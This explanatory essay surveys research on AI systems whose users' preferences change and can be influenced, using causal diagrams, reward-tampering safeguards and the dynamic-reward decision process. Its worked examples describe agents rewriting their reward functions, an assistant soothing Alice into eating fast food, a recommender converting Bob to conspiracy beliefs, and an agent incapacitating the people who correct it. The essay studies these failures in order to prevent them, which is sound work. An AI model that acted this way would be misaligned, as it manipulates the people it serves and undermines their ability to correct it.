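# Human preferences that change over time and that an AI agent can influence

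## What does it mean to treat human preferences as variables in a causal diagram?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people want them to. Most of its methods rely on a reward function, a rule that assigns each situation a number for how good it is. Developers write or learn this rule on a person's behalf, then train the system to get the highest total it can. The rule stays fixed throughout, but people change their minds, and an assistant or news feed they use every day can help change them. A smaller line of research models this by giving the person's preferences a separate value at each moment and letting the system's actions affect the later values.

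*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and so asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her fast food. The rule "Do what Alice wants" doesn't settle what the assistant should do, because Alice has wanted both things.

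Now suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging good habits. So it soothes her, and she eats badly, feels no guilt about it and ends up truly satisfied. Alice might have found this outcome horrifying when she made her first request.

In the first half of the story, Alice's preferences change without the assistant's influence, and in the second half the assistant changes them and gets a better score for doing so. A model with one fixed reward function cannot represent either change.

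Other people's preferences change too, as Alice's do. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects findings from psychology and economics on how this happens. People plan in advance to wait for a better reward, then take the immediate one when the moment comes. Priorities shift between adolescence and old age. After choosing between two options, people tend to value the chosen one more, mostly when their initial preference was weak. The review also describes abstract values such as security and benevolence as fairly persistent, so the evidence for change is much stronger for what someone wants tonight than for what they care about most.

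### Markov decision processes

The standard mathematical model of an agent acting over many time steps is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (the ways the world can be), a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier matters: the current state holds everything relevant to what comes next. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward:

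E[R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …]

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which an agent walks around a grid and can push rocks and diamonds. At each step, its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) models media recommendation in the same way. The state is a record of the user's recent behaviour, such as how often they clicked on each category of article in the last hour, six hours and day. An action is an item to recommend, and the reward comes from engagement, such as clicks or likes. The model represents the user only through their clicks and omits whatever caused them to click.

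### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Influence diagrams were first developed to help people make decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used them to predict how machine learning systems trained on a given objective would behave.

The graph has three kinds of node. Squares are decision nodes, where the agent chooses. Diamonds are utility nodes, whose expected sum the agent maximises. Circles are chance nodes, which cover everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first may causally affect the second. Arrows into a decision node are dashed and are called information links, which show what the agent can observe when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop.

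In the model behind a causal diagram, each chance or utility variable is a function of the nodes with arrows into it and some random noise. A decision node has no function until the agent picks a policy. The diagram shows only the arrows, not the functions.

In the causal diagram of an MDP, each state Sₜ has arrows to the reward Rₜ and the next state Sₜ₊₁. Each action Aₜ also has an arrow to Sₜ₊₁. A dashed information link runs from Sₜ to Aₜ because the agent sees the state before it acts.

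### Three drawings of what a person wants

The simplest option is not to give preferences a variable of their own. In the rocks-and-diamonds example, the rule "diamonds good, rocks bad" is a fixed part of the function represented by the arrow from state to reward. The agent knows the rule, and nothing can change it.

A second option adds one chance node, Θ, for what the person wants, with an arrow to every reward. No information link runs from Θ to a decision, because the agent doesn't know its value. Later decisions instead have information links from earlier states, actions and rewards, which the agent uses to infer Θ. Much of the work on learning human preferences uses this structure. An assistant built on it would treat Alice's two requests as evidence about a single fixed preference. It might conclude that the first request was a passing mood or that the second was a lapse, but it could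 not conclude that her preference had changed.

The third drawing replaces Θ with a chain of preference nodes, θ₁ → θ₂ → θ₃, one for each time step. Each node has an arrow to the reward at its own step. The drawing also adds an arrow from each action to the next preference node (A₁ → θ₂ and A₂ → θ₃), so what the assistant does on Monday can now affect what Alice wants on Tuesday.

Several groups working on recommender systems have arrived at roughly this causal structure. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue for it with the example of two students who have clicked on the same three articles about campus politics. One cares about politics, and the other clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their click records are identical, so the recommender is in the same state with both, but the politically minded student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Something outside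 the record must explain the difference, and the preference node represents it. The example is a good argument for including the node, but it doesn't support the arrow from the agent's action into it. That arrow depends on the separate, more ordinary idea that what people read can change their interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans claim only that this can happen and offer no model of how.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives a more detailed model. It represents the user's preferences at time t as a vector uₜ and scores an item x by the product uₜᵀx. The user sees a list of items and picks one. The user's internal state, which includes uₜ, then changes in a way that depends on its previous value and the list shown. The recommender observes only the user's choices, never uₜ.

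Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, draw the most general version of the diagram. They split the world at each step into an ordinary part, Sₜ, and a "delicate" part, Zₜ, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. They give a person's political beliefs as an example. Arrows run from actions and ordinary states to the next delicate state, which in turn affects the reward and the rest of the world.

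Whoever draws the diagram partly decides what a preference node includes. Carroll and colleagues treat θ as the person's whole "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how they would evaluate an action, including beliefs and emotions. They do this because current techniques for learning a reward function from human behaviour can't separate these factors, so the learned function will contain them all. This broad definition has some odd results, such as counting it as a change in preferences when a man who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants breakfast. The modeller can avoid this by treating hunger as part of the ordinary state, but nobody has a clean general method for deciding where the other factors belong.

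### Preferences, feedback and the implemented reward function

A real system cannot observe θ directly. It learns what the person wants from feedback, such as ratings, clicks, choices or words. Its score comes from an implemented reward function, usually a computer program, which may not match what the person wants. In Alice's case, the preference is what she wants to eat, the feedback is her order or her thumbs-up, and the implemented reward function is the code that turns the thumbs-up into a number.

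These need separate nodes, because an agent could interfere with any of them. The assistant might alter the scoring code. It might tell Alice that the burger is low in salt, so that she approves a meal she would otherwise have refused. Or it might bring her round to not caring about salt. Each can raise the score, and only the last changes what she values. (Telling the last two apart from the outside is hard, since both show up as a thumbs-up.)

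In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues write Θ* for the intended reward function, Θₜ for the one implemented at time t, and Dₜ for the data that the user provides. The agent receives R(Sₜ; Θₜ), while the reward that matters is R(Sₜ; Θ*). Their diagram therefore contains a chain Θ₁, Θ₂, Θ₃ that is easy to mistake for the chain of preference nodes, but it represents successive versions of a program. Θ* has no time index because Everitt and colleagues deliberately consider only one fixed, intended task.

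### The path criterion

With the nodes in place, the diagram can help answer whether the agent stands to gain by changing one of them. The formal term is an instrumental control incentive, or control incentive for short. Everitt and colleagues, in the incentives paper, define it through a hypothetical. Take a variable X and let the agent follow an optimal policy. Now imagine that X alone takes the value it would have had under some other decision d, while that switch has no effect on anything except through X. If expected utility comes out different, and does so for every optimal policy, there is a control incentive on X. In symbols:

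E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here o is what the agent observes before deciding, and U(X_d) is the total utility when X behaves as if the decision had been d.

A diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to X and on to a utility node. Readers can check this from the diagram alone, without calculating anything.

If no path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision does not affect X, and if no path leads from X to utility, changing X does not affect utility. In either case, the two sides of the formula are equal, so there is no incentive. For the other half of the proof, Everitt and colleagues show that whenever both paths exist, one can choose functions for the nodes that produce an incentive.

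A diagram that admits an incentive shows only that the incentive is possible, whereas a missing path rules it out, whatever the numerical values and however capable the agent. The arrow from θ₂ to R₂ means that reward can depend on the preference, but the actual reward function might ignore it. For example, if a user clicks equally often whatever opinions she holds, the recommender gains nothing by shifting them, even though the diagram has a path through her opinions. Everitt and colleagues state the rule in the reward-tampering paper, where they say that a diagram can establish that an agent lacks an instrumental goal but not that it has one.

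By this test, only the last of the three diagrams allows a control incentive. If preferences are a constant, there is no node to influence. If they are a hidden fixed variable Θ, there is a node, but no arrow leads into it from any action, so the agent can gain by learning about Θ but not by changing it. If they form a chain, the path A₁ → θ₂ → R₂ is open, so the agent's first action can affect the later reward by changing preferences.

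The reassuring conclusion about the fixed Θ deserves some suspicion because it depends on the modeler's choice to leave out an arrow from the agent's actions to Θ. If a real person's preferences can be influenced, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to that person. The theory takes the causal relationships as given and provides no way to check them.

The test also does not measure how strong an incentive is. It covers only a single decision, although choosing a whole policy for an MDP counts as one. It ignores side effects as well. An agent may change someone's preferences without gaining anything from the change, and the test will correctly show no control incentive.

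### The content-recommendation diagram

Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to a system that chooses posts to show a user. The diagram has five nodes. The decision node is which posts to show, and the utility node is clicks. The other three are the user's original opinions, a model of those opinions that the system can consult, and the user's influenced opinions, which are the ones they hold after seeing the posts. The original and influenced opinions, one before the decision and one after, form about the shortest chain of preference nodes one could draw.

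The system would benefit from setting the original opinions, since they affect clicks, but no arrow runs to them from the decision, so the criterion rules out a control incentive there. Posts do affect the influenced opinions, which in turn affect clicks, so the criterion allows a control incentive on those. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a recommender might exploit this by showing posts that stir strong emotions, because a more emotional user may be easier to predict, which could raise the click rate. They offer this as a possibility consistent with the diagram, which can't show that any real recommender does it.

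They also show that changing the objective can close the path. Instead of rewarding actual clicks, the designers could reward the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. There is then no path from the influenced opinions to utility. This works only if the model predicts the original user's behavior, so the problem returns if its training data already contain the effect of earlier posts. One remedy is to train the model on posts offered individually. Posts would still influence opinions, but the system would no longer have an incentive to influence them in a particular way.

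Drawing preferences as a chain doesn't show what an agent gains by changing what someone wants. That takes a quantitative model, such as the dynamic-reward decision process of Carroll and colleagues, an MDP in which the person's reward function changes along with the state. The diagram also doesn't show which changes count as corruption, because the arrow from A₁ to θ₂ looks the same whether the assistant taught Alice about nutrition or wore her down.

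Even if θ is part of the chain's state and the reward depends on θ as well as the rest of the state, someone still has to decide which θ to use to score each step, and so which version of the person to serve. When the fast food arrives, the relevant preferences could be the ones Alice had when she ordered it, the ones she had when she asked the assistant to refuse, or the ones she will have afterwards.

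## Which safeguards against reward tampering assume that preferences are fixed?

Some existing agent designs specify which version of a reward function should be used for scoring. Researchers devised them to stop an agent from rewriting its own scoring program, on the assumption that its job remains what Everitt and colleagues call "a fixed, intended task". How much of each safeguard still works when Alice can change her mind, and her assistant can help her do it, depends on where the design uses that assumption.

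### How the designs work when the task is fixed

Everitt and colleagues extend the rocks-and-diamonds grid so that the agent can tamper with its reward function. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the implemented reward function initially rewards rocks. The user occupies one square and corrects the function if the agent passes. Two other squares hold the function's values for rocks and diamonds, and stepping on either square flips the sign of its value. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both values to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

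They define tampering as influencing the implemented reward function by breaking a condition the user relies on. Here, the conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user or touch the two number squares. If these conditions hold, the user can hope that the implemented reward function will come to match the intended one.

**Current-reward-function optimisation** is a remedy they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite themselves. The agent scores every plan by the reward function in force at the moment of planning. At time k, an ordinary agent maximises

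R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

and this one maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

Rewriting tomorrow's function can't directly raise a score that the agent calculates with today's.

Tomorrow, though, the agent will plan with tomorrow's function, and it may undo today's work. It might push rocks into the goal area for a while and then push them out to make room for diamonds. The design has two versions, which Everitt and colleagues call "TI-considering" and "TI-ignoring" (TI stands for time-inconsistency). The TI-considering agent takes into account that its later actions will follow another function. That is a loss by today's function, so the agent has a reason to keep the function as it is. In the grid it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The TI-ignoring agent plans as if today's function will govern all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the number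 squares, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

Designers may get one version or the other without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which learns from the best available next action, may naturally ignore the change. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the next action the agent actually takes, may plan for it.

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), an older report that the reward-tampering paper replaced, states more bluntly that under the planning version, an agent could stop new data from changing its reward function by incapacitating the people who supply the data. The ignoring version has a milder fault. If the agent has worked out that people disapprove of stealing but its reward function doesn't yet reflect this, it will steal until people notice and correct the function.

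**Direct learning** does away with the implemented reward function, at least conceptually. The agent maximises expected reward under the intended reward function Θ*, a hidden constant that it cannot change and must infer from the user's words and actions. It can influence this evidence, but the evidence matters only through the agent's own later choices, so influencing it gains the agent only better information. In the grid, the agent visits the user as soon as possible.

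This has drawbacks even for a fixed task. Nobody observes Θ*, so the agent can't learn from data how feedback relates to it, and the designers must specify that relation themselves. An incentive to gather information can also lead to harmful behavior. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences.

**The counterfactual reward function** is the one that would have applied if the agent had followed a fixed policy, π^safe, not optimised for reward. The agent uses this function to score what actually happens. In the grid, an agent following π^safe would walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the function would then have rewarded diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. The design ignores real corrections that the user would not have made under π^safe. Everitt and Hutter add that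 the agent can't ask for information it lacks and must rely on π^safe happening to lead to a situation that would have supplied it.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives general definitions that cover both direct learning and the counterfactual design. It describes a learning process ρ by P(R | h, ρ), the probability that ρ gives to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations.

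The process is **uninfluenceable** if there is a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the environment μ alone, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

where ξ is the agent's prior over environments. In other words, the environment settles which reward function is right, and the history only helps the agent work out which environment it is in.

Being **unriggable** is a weaker condition. Write e_ρ(h) for the average of the reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point hₘ onward, the expected value

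Σ_h P(h | hₘ, π, ξ) e_ρ(h)

is the same for every policy π. The agent's actions may affect what it learns on a particular occasion, but they can't push the average in any direction.

Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The banker reward function gives a reward of 10, and the doctor reward function gives 1. If the parents are sure to agree but the child doesn't know on which career, the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because banker and doctor are equally likely whichever parent the child asks. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the process is riggable,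 because the child can pick the reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

Riggable learning can lead an agent to choose an action that every reward function it might learn ranks below another action. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, the child still asks her, since 9 is more than 1, even though both reward functions rank asking her below asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does this when it maximises the value of what it learns.

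An agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable process, as a chess example shows. A coin toss decides which colour the agent plays, and it is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function has a one-half chance of being selected whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But the agent swaps them because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

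Armstrong and colleagues also trained Q-learning agents on a small grid containing the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent learned to ask neither of them and take the money. Given its uncertainty, it expected a reward of 4.9, but the reward according to the mother's answer was −0.1. The counterfactual agent, which used the answer the mother would have given, went for the stethoscope and received 0.9. When the parents answered independently, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but received a true reward of 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent. These figures illustrate the mechanism well, but they are weaker evidence about which design is better, because the experiment stipulates that the mother's answer is correct.

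The counterfactual method can turn any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. It is like telling an agent to maximise whatever reward people would have written in an envelope if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what people would have written.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an unriggable one must settle a lot in advance. This is a problem for an assistant, because a user who changes her mind is asking to modify the process while it runs.

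### Replacing the fixed task with a chain

Carroll and colleagues classify the reward-tampering paper's approach as scoring by a person's initial preferences, and warn that this can lead to lock-in, where the agent holds the person to what they wanted at one moment. The derivation below is not from any of these papers. For each design, it replaces Θ* with the chain of preference nodes that the agent's actions can affect, and applies the path criterion again.

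Direct learning loses its main guarantee because the path A₁ → θ₂ → R₂ is now open, so the assistant can gain by changing what Alice wants. It still has an incentive to learn her preferences accurately and no reason to falsify her feedback for its own sake, since that would only mislead it about θ.

Everitt and Hutter defend direct learning on the grounds that a Bayesian agent cannot plan to shift its beliefs in a particular direction, which is true when the beliefs are about something constant. But Alice's preferences can change. If the assistant intends to influence Alice tonight so that she wants fast food, it can be certain today that tomorrow it will believe she wants it.

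A two-step example shows what this does to the assistant's choices. At step 1 Alice wants to eat healthily, which we can write as θ₁ = h. The assistant can support her, which she scores at 5, or soothe her worries, which she scores at 3. Soothing turns h into f, a preference for fast food, while support leaves h as it is. At step 2 the assistant chooses her meal, with these scores:

| Alice's preference at step 2 | Healthy meal | Fast food |
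|---|---|---|
| h | 6 | 0 |
| f | 2 | 10 |

If each step is scored by her preference at the time, support followed by a healthy meal scores 5 + 6 = 11, and soothing followed by fast food scores 3 + 10 = 13, so the assistant soothes her. If both steps are scored by θ₁, support followed by a healthy meal still scores 11, but soothing followed by a healthy meal scores 3 + 6 = 9, so the assistant supports her.

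Soothing wins under the first rule only because f gives fast food a score above 8. If that score were 7, soothing would total 10 and the assistant would support her under either rule.

Designers could also keep Θ* constant in a direct learner's model even though Alice's actual preferences change. The assistant would then not plan to soothe her, but it would again misread her later requests as evidence about a single fixed preference.

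Scoring by θ₁ closes the path A₁ → θ₂ → R₂ because θ₂ no longer affects the reward. An assistant that freezes θ₁ permanently has no reason to soothe Alice, but it also doesn't respond if her preferences change for reasons of her own. Current-reward-function optimisation is less rigid because it reads her preference afresh at each step. At step 1, the ignoring version scores supporting her at 11 and soothing her at 9, so it supports her, and at step 2 it serves whatever she then wants. The planning version also supports her, but by a wider margin, because it predicts that after soothing her it would serve fast food. Since h scores fast food at 0, soothing is worth only 3 to this version.

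### When Alice changes by herself

Now suppose that Alice drifts from h to f by step 2 whether the assistant supports or soothes her, and that the assistant has a third action, nagging, which she scores at 1 and which keeps her at h. Adding nagging to the earlier case would have changed nothing, because it would total at most 7 there and the assistant would choose something else under every design. The safe policy in the counterfactual design is to support her at step 1.

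| Design | If only soothing changes her | If she drifts by herself |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning of a changing preference | Soothe, fast food | Support, fast food |
| First preference frozen | Support, healthy meal | Support, healthy meal |
| Current preference, ignoring version | Support, healthy meal | Support, fast food |
| Current preference, planning version | Support, healthy meal | Nag, healthy meal |
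| Counterfactual preference | Support, healthy meal | Support, fast food |

Direct learning behaves well in the drifting case. The person will want fast food anyway, so the agent has no need to soothe her. It supports her and serves the burger, for a total of 15. The frozen design serves a healthy meal, which she now scores at 2, when she would have scored the burger at 10. Whether that is loyalty or disregard depends on how much authority her earlier wishes have, which is a separate dispute.

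The planning version tries to keep Alice from changing her mind, which is worse than disregarding the change. Judged by h, supporting her scores only 5 + 0 = 5, because her preferences will drift and the assistant will then serve fast food. Nagging scores 1 + 6 = 7, so the assistant nags. This incentive to preserve the current function might even help if the function were a scoring program, since it would protect the program from accidents.

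A related safeguard in the 2018 report has this fault to a greater degree. Everitt and Hutter describe a corruption test that permits a policy only if the expected future belief about the right reward function equals the current belief. The belief starts at h. Support and soothing both lead predictably to f, so both fail the test, and only nagging passes. They also mention a variant that compares the expected belief with the belief expected under a default policy. This variant correctly permits support and rejects nagging.

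In this table the ignoring version and the counterfactual design behave identically and arguably best, but with both, the assistant can still change Alice by accident. In the earlier case where only soothing changes her, suppose she scores soothing at 6 rather than 3. Both designs then calculate an expected total of 6 + 6 = 12 for soothing and 11 for support, so both soothe her to gain the extra point at step 1. She becomes f as a side effect. The ignoring version then drops its plan for a healthy meal and serves fast food, while the counterfactual design still serves the healthy meal, which she now scores at 2.

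### The person who would have existed

As that last meal shows, the counterfactual design scores the world by the preferences Alice would have had under the safe policy, even if her actual preferences are different. In the drifting case, the two sets of preferences are the same because hers would have drifted anyway. They differ whenever the assistant itself has changed her preferences, including for the better. If it teaches her to cook at her own request and she comes to love vegetables, it will keep choosing dinners to suit the tastes she would have had without the lessons.

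Carroll and colleagues analyse a similar approach, the natural shifts reward, and put path-specific objectives in the same class. The natural shifts reward weights each possible preference at time t by its probability under the inaction policy, in which the agent always does nothing. Their main objection is that this approach forgoes the chance for the AI to help people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened without it.

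The design also depends heavily on the choice of safe policy. In the grid, walking to the user and staying there is an easy choice, because the user's correction doesn't depend on subtle details of the visit. There may be no such neutral way to treat a person. Suppose Alice stays at h if someone supports her and slides to f if left alone. The design then scores step 2 by h if the safe policy is to support her, and by f if it is to say nothing.

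With the silent baseline, the assistant supports Alice at step 1, because she scores that at 5, and this keeps her at h. It then serves her fast food, because she would have wanted it without that support. The total is 15 under the counterfactual preferences, but the real Alice scores her meal at 0.

### The privacy assumption

The results for current-reward-function optimisation also depend on the reward function being *private* to the agent, which Everitt and colleagues define as affecting the state of the world only through the agent's actions. In the diagram, no arrow runs from Θₜ to any state. This is plausible for a program running inside a machine, but they note that if others can see the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

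Preference nodes are rarely private, because people act on what they want. Alice's preferences affect how she shops, cooks and orders food. Adding an arrow from θ₂ to a later state S₃ to represent this creates the path A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₃, even if the assistant scores S₃ by θ₁. Her later preferences no longer determine how S₃ is scored, but they still affect its score by changing S₃ itself.

The result changes if Alice orders her own meal in the drifting case. Judged by θ₁, support is worth 5 + 0 = 5, because she drifts and orders fast food, while nagging is worth 1 + 6 = 7. Both the frozen design and the ignoring version therefore nag. When the assistant controlled the menu, both valued support at 11 and had no reason to nag. Letting Alice order gives the ignoring version an incentive to influence the preference node, which it was supposed not to have.

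The counterfactual design fails in a similar way. Suppose Alice needs support to stay at h, the baseline is still silence, and she orders for herself. Under silence she would move to f, so the design scores step 2 by f. If the assistant supports her, she stays at h and orders a healthy meal, for a total of 5 + 2 = 7. If it soothes her, she moves to f and orders fast food, for a total of 3 + 10 = 13. The assistant therefore scores higher by changing Alice's preferences to the ones she would have had under silence.

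Designers could restore privacy by having the assistant make every decision that depends on Alice's preferences. This would close the path, but Alice could no longer act on what she wants, which seems a bad tradeoff.

Two further assumptions fit people badly. Everitt and colleagues assume, at least for the planning version, that the reward function is *uninformative* about how the state will change, but what Alice wants is very informative about what will be in her fridge next week. They also assume that it is *state-based*, meaning that it scores states of the world and never later versions of itself. But when Alice asked her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, she was expressing a view about her own later wishes. If θ₁ gives a low score to becoming f, an assistant that scores by θ₁ can gain by preventing the change, however private her preferences are. Removing that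 incentive would mean ignoring part of what she asked for.

The reward-tampering paper also describes safeguards for the input to the reward function, which an agent might corrupt by, for instance, taping pictures of diamonds over its camera lens. One remedy is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, which draw on everything it has seen, including the taping. This remedy doesn't assume that preferences are fixed, but it offers no protection when they change. It may keep an assistant from fooling itself that Alice is content, but if soothing really makes her content with fast food, the belief is accurate and the reward goes up.

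### What "uninfluenceable" covers

Under the definitions of Armstrong and colleagues, learning what Alice wants at step 2 is riggable in the original example, because soothing guarantees the answer f and support guarantees h. This is so even though every inference the assistant makes about her is correct. Learning what she wanted at step 1 is uninfluenceable, and so is learning what she would have wanted at step 2 under a safe policy. If she drifts to f and nothing can stop her, learning what she wants at step 2 is also uninfluenceable, and an assistant can follow her new preferences. Once nagging becomes possible, the process is riggable again.

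There is a loophole, though, because Armstrong and colleagues let a reward function score complete histories, which can include Alice's changes of mind. A designer could therefore write one permanent function that adds up her scores for each step, using her preference at the time. A process that always returns this function has nothing to learn, so it is uninfluenceable. The function also gives soothing 13 and support 11. Armstrong and colleagues come close to this point in a footnote, where they say that one can't tell from the combined reward function an agent ends up maximising whether the learning process behind it was riggable. That is why they judge the process and not the resulting behaviour.

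Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Carroll and colleagues call a person's reward function "uninfluenceable" if every policy leads to the same distribution over sequences of preferences as the inaction policy does. Whether this holds depends on the person and the setting, so designers can't ensure it by choosing a better learning process. If Alice talked to an assistant every day, her reward function would almost certainly fail this condition, even if the assistant learned from her in a way that met Armstrong and colleagues' definition.

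## When does an agent gain by changing what a person wants?

In the two-step example, whether the assistant gained by soothing Alice depended on the scores. The dynamic-reward decision process (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues lets us ask more generally when changing what a person wants raises an agent's total score.

### The dynamic-reward decision process

A DR-MDP has five parts, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions, as in an ordinary Markov decision process. Θ is the set of all the preferences the person could come to have. (In the earlier diagram with a fixed preference, the same letter stood for one hidden constant.)

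The transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the joint probability of the next state and preference, given the current state and preference and the agent's action. A person's preferences can therefore change both in response to the agent and on their own.

The last part is a family of reward functions, one for each θ in Θ. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person would give a transition if their preference were θ. Each function can score any transition, including one that happens while the person has a different preference. For example, if a man gives up drinking, his old and new preferences can each be used to score both his drunk evenings and his sober ones.

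Carroll and colleagues define each R_θ as what the best available reward-learning method would return for a person in state of mind θ. They also assume that some policy can produce each preference in Θ, and that the designer knows all of these preferences and how they change. Nobody knows this about a real person, but an agent can gain from influence without knowing it. A recommender that learns by trial and error can do so without any variable for preferences, as long as some sequences of posts reliably lead to more clicks.

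### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example is Bob, who could become a conspiracy theorist. At each step, an AI system either does nothing or shows him conspiracy content. If it shows him the content, he is a believer at the next step. If it does nothing, he has his original outlook at the next step, even if he was a believer before. There is only one external state, so the scores depend only on the action and on which Bob gives them:

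| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Unconverted Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step, whatever the person wants at the time. The system should never show Bob conspiracy content if unconverted Bob's reward function scores every step, even when he is a believer and wants it, while it should always show it if converted Bob's does, even when he doesn't want it.

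A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ in Θ, and Bob's is an example. An ordinary MDP can't be ambiguous in this way because it has only one reward function. A DR-MDP with two reward functions can also be unambiguous. For example, if converted Bob regretted his conversion enough to score inaction above 100, both the original and the converted Bob would want the system to do nothing.

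Now suppose that the system's reward at each step is the score Bob gives at that moment. This is the real-time reward, one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare:

R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error) already use something close to it, because a click reflects what the user wants when clicking.

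Bob starts out unconverted. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 10 + 10 = 20. Showing him conspiracy content twice earns −100 from unconverted Bob and then 100 from converted Bob, a total of 0, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30, and showing the content every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system converts him. Plans that mix the two actions never do better than the best of these. (One of the paper's appendices lists the conversion as optimal at every horizon, but with these scores that is true only if Bob starts out as a believer.)

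The three-step totals depend heavily on who gives the scores:

| Plan | Unconverted Bob scores every step | Converted Bob scores every step | Bob scores each step as it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing three times | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Show conspiracy content three times | −300 | 300 | 100 |

The real-time total of 100 counts unconverted Bob's objection once. After that, he is no longer there to object.

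### Influence compared with inaction

To say that the system influenced Bob, one has to say what he would have been like otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, π_noop, as the baseline. Write ξ^θ for a sequence of preferences, θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ and so on. The probability distribution over such sequences under inaction, P(ξ^θ | π_noop), is the person's natural reward evolution. A policy π influences the person if

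P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for that objective influences the person. In Bob's case, real-time reward creates an influence incentive over three steps but not over two. The word "every" matters when there are ties. If converted Bob scored conspiracy content at 120, both two-step plans would earn 20. Real-time reward would then create no influence incentive, because the system could do nothing and still earn the maximum.

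This definition does not depend on whether the influence is good. Teaching someone to read and radicalising them may well both count. Preventing a change also counts. Alice was going to drift towards fast food by herself, so the assistant that nagged her into not changing influenced her, while the one that supported her did not.

The definition is also all-or-nothing, so a slightly greater liking for jazz counts just as much as Bob's conversion. Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring how much preferences change. If preferences are represented as probability distributions over actions or rankings, a standard statistical distance, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, can measure how far apart two of them are. They would limit both the shift at any single step and the total shift over the period.

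Choosing a baseline is harder than the notation suggests, because many systems cannot do nothing. A news feed, for example, has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because they guess that a feed ranked by upvotes would show it by default. They concede that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran point out that for an educational system, the right baseline may be a human tutor. A system that turned its pupils into keen readers would then count as influencing them only if a tutor would not have done the same.

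### Why long horizons favour influence

An agent's optimisation horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up its reward. If the system converts Bob, it receives −100 at the first step and 100 at every later step. If it does nothing, it receives 10 at every step. Converting Bob therefore loses 110 at the first step and gains 90 at each later step, so it yields more total reward only if the horizon is at least three steps.

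Even if Bob objected more strongly, the system would still convert him given a long enough horizon. Suppose unconverted Bob scored conspiracy content at −10,000. The system would convert him if its horizon were 113 steps or longer. At 113 steps, conversion would earn 1,200 and inaction 1,130. Someone scrolling through short videos could watch 113 of them in an evening.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this as Theorem 1, for finite DR-MDPs with two reward functions and deterministic transitions. The person starts with one reward function and switches permanently to the other only if the agent takes a particular action in a state it can reach.

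Write r̄ for the average real-time reward per step in the long run, that is, the total over h steps divided by h as h goes to infinity. Suppose some policy has a long-run average after the switch that is higher, by more than a positive amount ε, than that of the best policy that never causes the switch:

r̄(after the switch) − max r̄(without the switch) > ε

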